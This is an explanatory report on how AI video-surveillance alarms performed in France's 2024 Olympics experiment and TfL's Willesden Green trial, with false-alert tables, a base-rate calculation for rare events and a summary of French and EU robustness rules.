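### Alert counts from the 2024 Olympics

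The French experiment covered 33 events between April and December 2024, with about 800 cameras at some 70 places. The Paris police, the rail operator SNCF, the metro operator RATP and the city of Cannes used the software, which Wintics supplied in the Paris region and Videtics in Cannes. Both companies had trained their software on short video extracts, and it did not continue learning during use.

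The totals and percentages below are calculated from the counts that the Comité d'évaluation published.

| Operator and period | Event | Alerts | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | Intrusion | 1,546 | 324 | 21% |
| | Abandoned object | 193 | 151 | 78% |
| | Crowd density | 346 | 41 | 12% |
| SNCF, six events | Intrusion | 893 | 233 | 26% |
| | Abandoned object | 629 | 423 | 67% |
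| Paris police, Paralympics | Crowd density | 401 | 42 | 10% |
| | Wrong-way movement | 21 | 0 | 0% |
| | Fire | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| | Crowd movement | 2 | 0 | 0% |

Correct alerts were often useless, such as an intrusion alert for a maintenance worker on the track. The RATP judged only 14 of its 1,569 correct alerts worth passing to its command post, partly because so many staff were already on the spot. Of the SNCF's 270 abandoned-object alerts during the Olympics, 168 were false, including 94 caused by station furniture. Another 81 were correct but came from cleaning equipment, and the SNCF considered the remaining 21 relevant.

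The SNCF says that more than 80 per cent of its 989 Olympic alerts were correct, but this is inconsistent with its other figures if its six events include the Olympics, as the wording implies. With 102 correct object alerts and 5 correct density alerts, a share above 80 per cent would require at least 685 correct intrusion alerts, but the SNCF counted only 660 over all six events. On these counts, at most about 78 per cent of the Olympic alerts were correct.

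Each operator also chose its own definitions and thresholds, so the table can't be used to rank them. The RATP set the speed threshold for detecting a crowd movement so high that the alarm never went off during the Olympics, so the absence of false alerts is weak evidence that the system is reliable.

### Light, camera position and crowding

The software worked much less well at night, even though the suppliers had designed it to work in the dark with infrared. Staff had set up the cameras in fine weather, and heavy rain at the start of the Olympics impaired some of the alarms. The software mistook puddles and reflections for abandoned objects. The operators switched some cameras off for a time because of the weather, so the alert counts leave out the worst conditions. The counts above don't separate day from night or wet from dry, so they can't be used to calculate a drop in accuracy like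 those in the corruption benchmarks.

The Comité d'évaluation reported that false alerts were more common farther from the camera. Operators often mount cameras high up to protect them from theft and damage, but people then appear smaller and at an awkward angle. If a camera is too close to a crowd, it may not show whole bodies. A knock can also turn a camera away from its intended area, causing false alerts and missed events until someone sets it up again.

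Crowding hid people from the intrusion alarm and made it harder to count tightly packed groups. It also caused errors in the abandoned-object alarm, which could not distinguish a bag's owner from a stranger who stopped beside it. This alarm worked best when the area around the bag was empty, which is unusual in a busy station.

Two faults resemble the temporal corruptions in the benchmarks. Cameras connected by 4G sometimes sent too few frames per second for the detection software to work properly. In Cannes, when the picture skipped while a vehicle was moving slowly or turning round, the software could not determine the vehicle's direction. The Comité d'évaluation gives no error rates for either fault. Both faults affected detection that needs information from several frames, so they are better evidence about action recognition than the far more numerous intrusion alerts.

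### Falls, weapons and missed events

Fall detection comes closest to action recognition, and the committee judged its performance very unsatisfactory. The Paris police found during setup that the software confused people with objects of similar size, and decided not to use it in operation. In Cannes, it mistook the pavement for a person on the ground. The software also had trouble distinguishing people who had fallen from people who had lain down deliberately. A still frame may look the same in both cases, so a model would need earlier frames to tell them apart.

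Cannes used a different supplier, so it is a partly separate test. At the 2024 film festival, its system produced 37,194 alerts. Staff dealt with 25,639 of them, none of which required an officer to go to the scene. The firearm alarm reacted to outstretched arms and people scratching their noses, and missed some police officers' weapons. At the later Christmas market, it detected soldiers' weapons and a toy gun. The Comité d'évaluation attributes the improvement to lower cameras, better settings and closer work with the supplier. Because these changes came together, the result does not show the effect of lowering the cameras alone.

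The operators rarely measured missed events, which requires people to watch the same video without relying on the alerts, or to stage events. The committee asked for staged tests, such as leaving a bag or entering a forbidden area, but the operators mostly did not run them. At Vaires-sur-Marne, a rowing venue east of Paris, the system detected two police patrols in a closed area. At the committee's request, the police confirmed that no other patrol had been there that day, so the system had missed none, though two patrols are a very small sample.

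### What France did next

Politicians drew different conclusions from the results. The Sénat concluded in a report that the experiment had not allowed a real evaluation of whether the technology was worthwhile. A report from the Assemblée nationale concluded that it was too early to judge and that the experiment should therefore continue. In April 2025, the Constitutional Council struck down an extension because it was unrelated to the transport bill that contained it, according to La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital rights group that opposes the technology. Parliament later extended the experiment to the end of 2027.

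In March 2026, the Paris police prefect, Patrice Faure, admitted to "mixed results" at the Games but argued that such systems improve as they receive more data, according to Public Sénat's *« L’IA, j’y crois beaucoup »*. The Olympic software could not have improved that way, because it did not learn during use and the law did not allow the operators to collect the videos for further training. Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »* reports that when the Senate voted on a further extension in May, the interior minister called the alarms indispensable, while a senator listed their failures on crowd movements and weapons.

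The law of 18 August 2026 extended the experiment to the end of 2030. It also allows the software at buildings and public places especially exposed to attack, not only around events. Clubic's *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale… comment la police surveille vraiment les manifestations* (2026) reports that lawyers were still waiting for the list of sites in early October. La Quadrature du Net asks in *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) whether the evaluation committee will continue. Permits are renewable and last up to three months, compared with one month before. Longer permits would allow better tests, since the same camera could record many nights and rainy days, but only if someone counts the missed events.

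### The trial at Willesden Green

TfL connected the alarms to the station's existing analogue cameras, which were about 20 years old. The main alarms generated over 44,000 alerts. The system closed 25,000 of these automatically and sent the other 19,000 or so to supervisors, an average of about 55 a day.

| Alarm | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Fare evasion | over 26,000 |
| Unauthorised access | over 7,000 |
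| Over the yellow line for more than 30 seconds | 2,194 |
| On a bench for more than 10 minutes | 1,953 |
| Unfolded bikes and e-scooters | 644 |
| Stranded customers | 127 |
| Unattended items | 76 |
| Arms raised | 66 |
| Wheelchairs | 59 |
| Weapons | 6 |

The alert totals include tests that staff staged to train and check the system. That may explain the six weapon alerts, because TfL recorded no weapon incidents during the trial. Supervisors could mark each alert as valid or invalid, but the published totals don't separate the two, so readers can't calculate the share of false alerts from them. Supervisors acknowledged over 60 per cent of the alerts they received, but that shows only that they responded.

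TfL originally wanted to detect aggression but lacked the training data, so it switched to detecting raised arms, which often accompany aggression. This is a much easier task for a model, but people also raise their arms to wave, and can attack without raising them. The 66 alerts therefore do not measure how well the system recognised violence.

Fare evasion is better evidence because the system had to detect what people did at the gates. It flagged parents walking through with their children as "tailgating", which caused a peak in alerts around school hours. TfL corrected this by ignoring anyone shorter than the gate, which does not make the model better at recognising tailgating. Staff also watched several hours of recordings to find fare evasion that the system had missed, and used these cases to improve it. Alerts then rose sharply, so the earlier version must have missed many cases,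 though TfL gives no miss rate.

Direct sunlight caused detection errors, and strong shadows over the benches affected some alarms. Image quality was so poor that TfL had to limit most alarms to small areas of the picture. The bike and scooter alarms produced so many false alerts that TfL switched them off. The alarm for a person on the floor evidently responded to posture more than to the act of falling. It detected several real falls, but it also went off for rough sleepers and for people sitting with their legs over the platform edge.

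Some failures happened before the model received any video. In September 2022, shortly before the launch, about 4 million frames reached the processor in ten minutes instead of the expected 330,000. They filled its memory, and it stopped processing frames. On another occasion, a graphics processor failed and the system stopped sending alerts. TfL noticed because planned test events triggered none, but in ordinary use such a failure would look the same as a day without incidents.

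TfL later supported a trial at Custom House, a station in east London, where software looks for people and objects on the rails while ignoring trains (Enfield Dispatch's *TfL considers using AI to improve passenger safety on platforms*). This is object detection, so even good results there would be little evidence of how well models recognise actions.

### Why rare events produce mostly false alerts

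A small loss of accuracy can matter a great deal when the event is rare. Suppose that one clip in 10,000 shows a relevant event, such as a fall. On clean video, the model detects 90 per cent of these events and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of the other clips. Corruption lowers detection to 75 per cent and raises false alarms to 2 per cent. All these numbers are assumptions. If p is the share of relevant clips, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

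share of alerts that are correct = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

| Per million clips | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Events detected | 90 | 75 |
| Events missed | 10 | 25 |
| False alerts | 9,999 | 19,998 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 0.89% | 0.37% |

Staff would have to check about 112 alerts to find one real event in clean video, and about 268 in corrupted video. Most of this increase comes from extra false alarms. If only the detection rate fell, 0.74 per cent of alerts would be correct, compared with 0.45 per cent if only false alarms rose.

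On corrupted video, the model misses two and a half times as many events as on clean video, and each alert is less than half as likely to be real. These failures barely affect accuracy over all clips, which falls from 99.0 per cent to 98.0 per cent, giving a relative robustness of .99.

For half its alerts to be correct at its detection rate on clean video, the model could give a false alarm on only about one in 11,000 ordinary clips. Some real systems do produce very few false alarms. The SNCF counted 656 false intrusion and object alerts in 56 days, about 12 a day. By comparison, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would give 3,600 a day if 100 cameras each recorded back-to-back ten-second clips for ten hours. Narrow zones and strict thresholds probably explain part of the SNCF system's low number, but they can also make a system miss more events.

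False alarms also tend to come in series, because a puddle or a bin can trigger the same camera repeatedly. Operators can set a minimum delay between alerts, and the RATP chose 30 seconds. A longer delay reduces the workload but may hide a real event that happens just after a false alarm.

### Robustness duties under EU law

The EU's AI Act classifies some uses of AI as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their working life, and as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those caused by their surroundings. Providers must also state the system's accuracy and how they measured it. The article sets no minimum score and doesn't list corruptions to test. A July 2026 change to the law means these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered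 by EU safety rules, such as machinery (*The National Law Review*, July 2026). A camera system's purpose determines whether it is high-risk, so an alarm that only counts people or watches a closed area may fall outside these duties.

The French law of 2023 was more specific about testing and required a trial phase in conditions similar to those in service, with a validation report. Before the ministry chose its suppliers, the national metrology laboratory also tested five products on videos the ministry had prepared. Even so, the Comité d'évaluation found that results in real surroundings differed from those in the laboratory, because the software's training images had not covered all the weather, lighting, crowds and equipment present in actual use.
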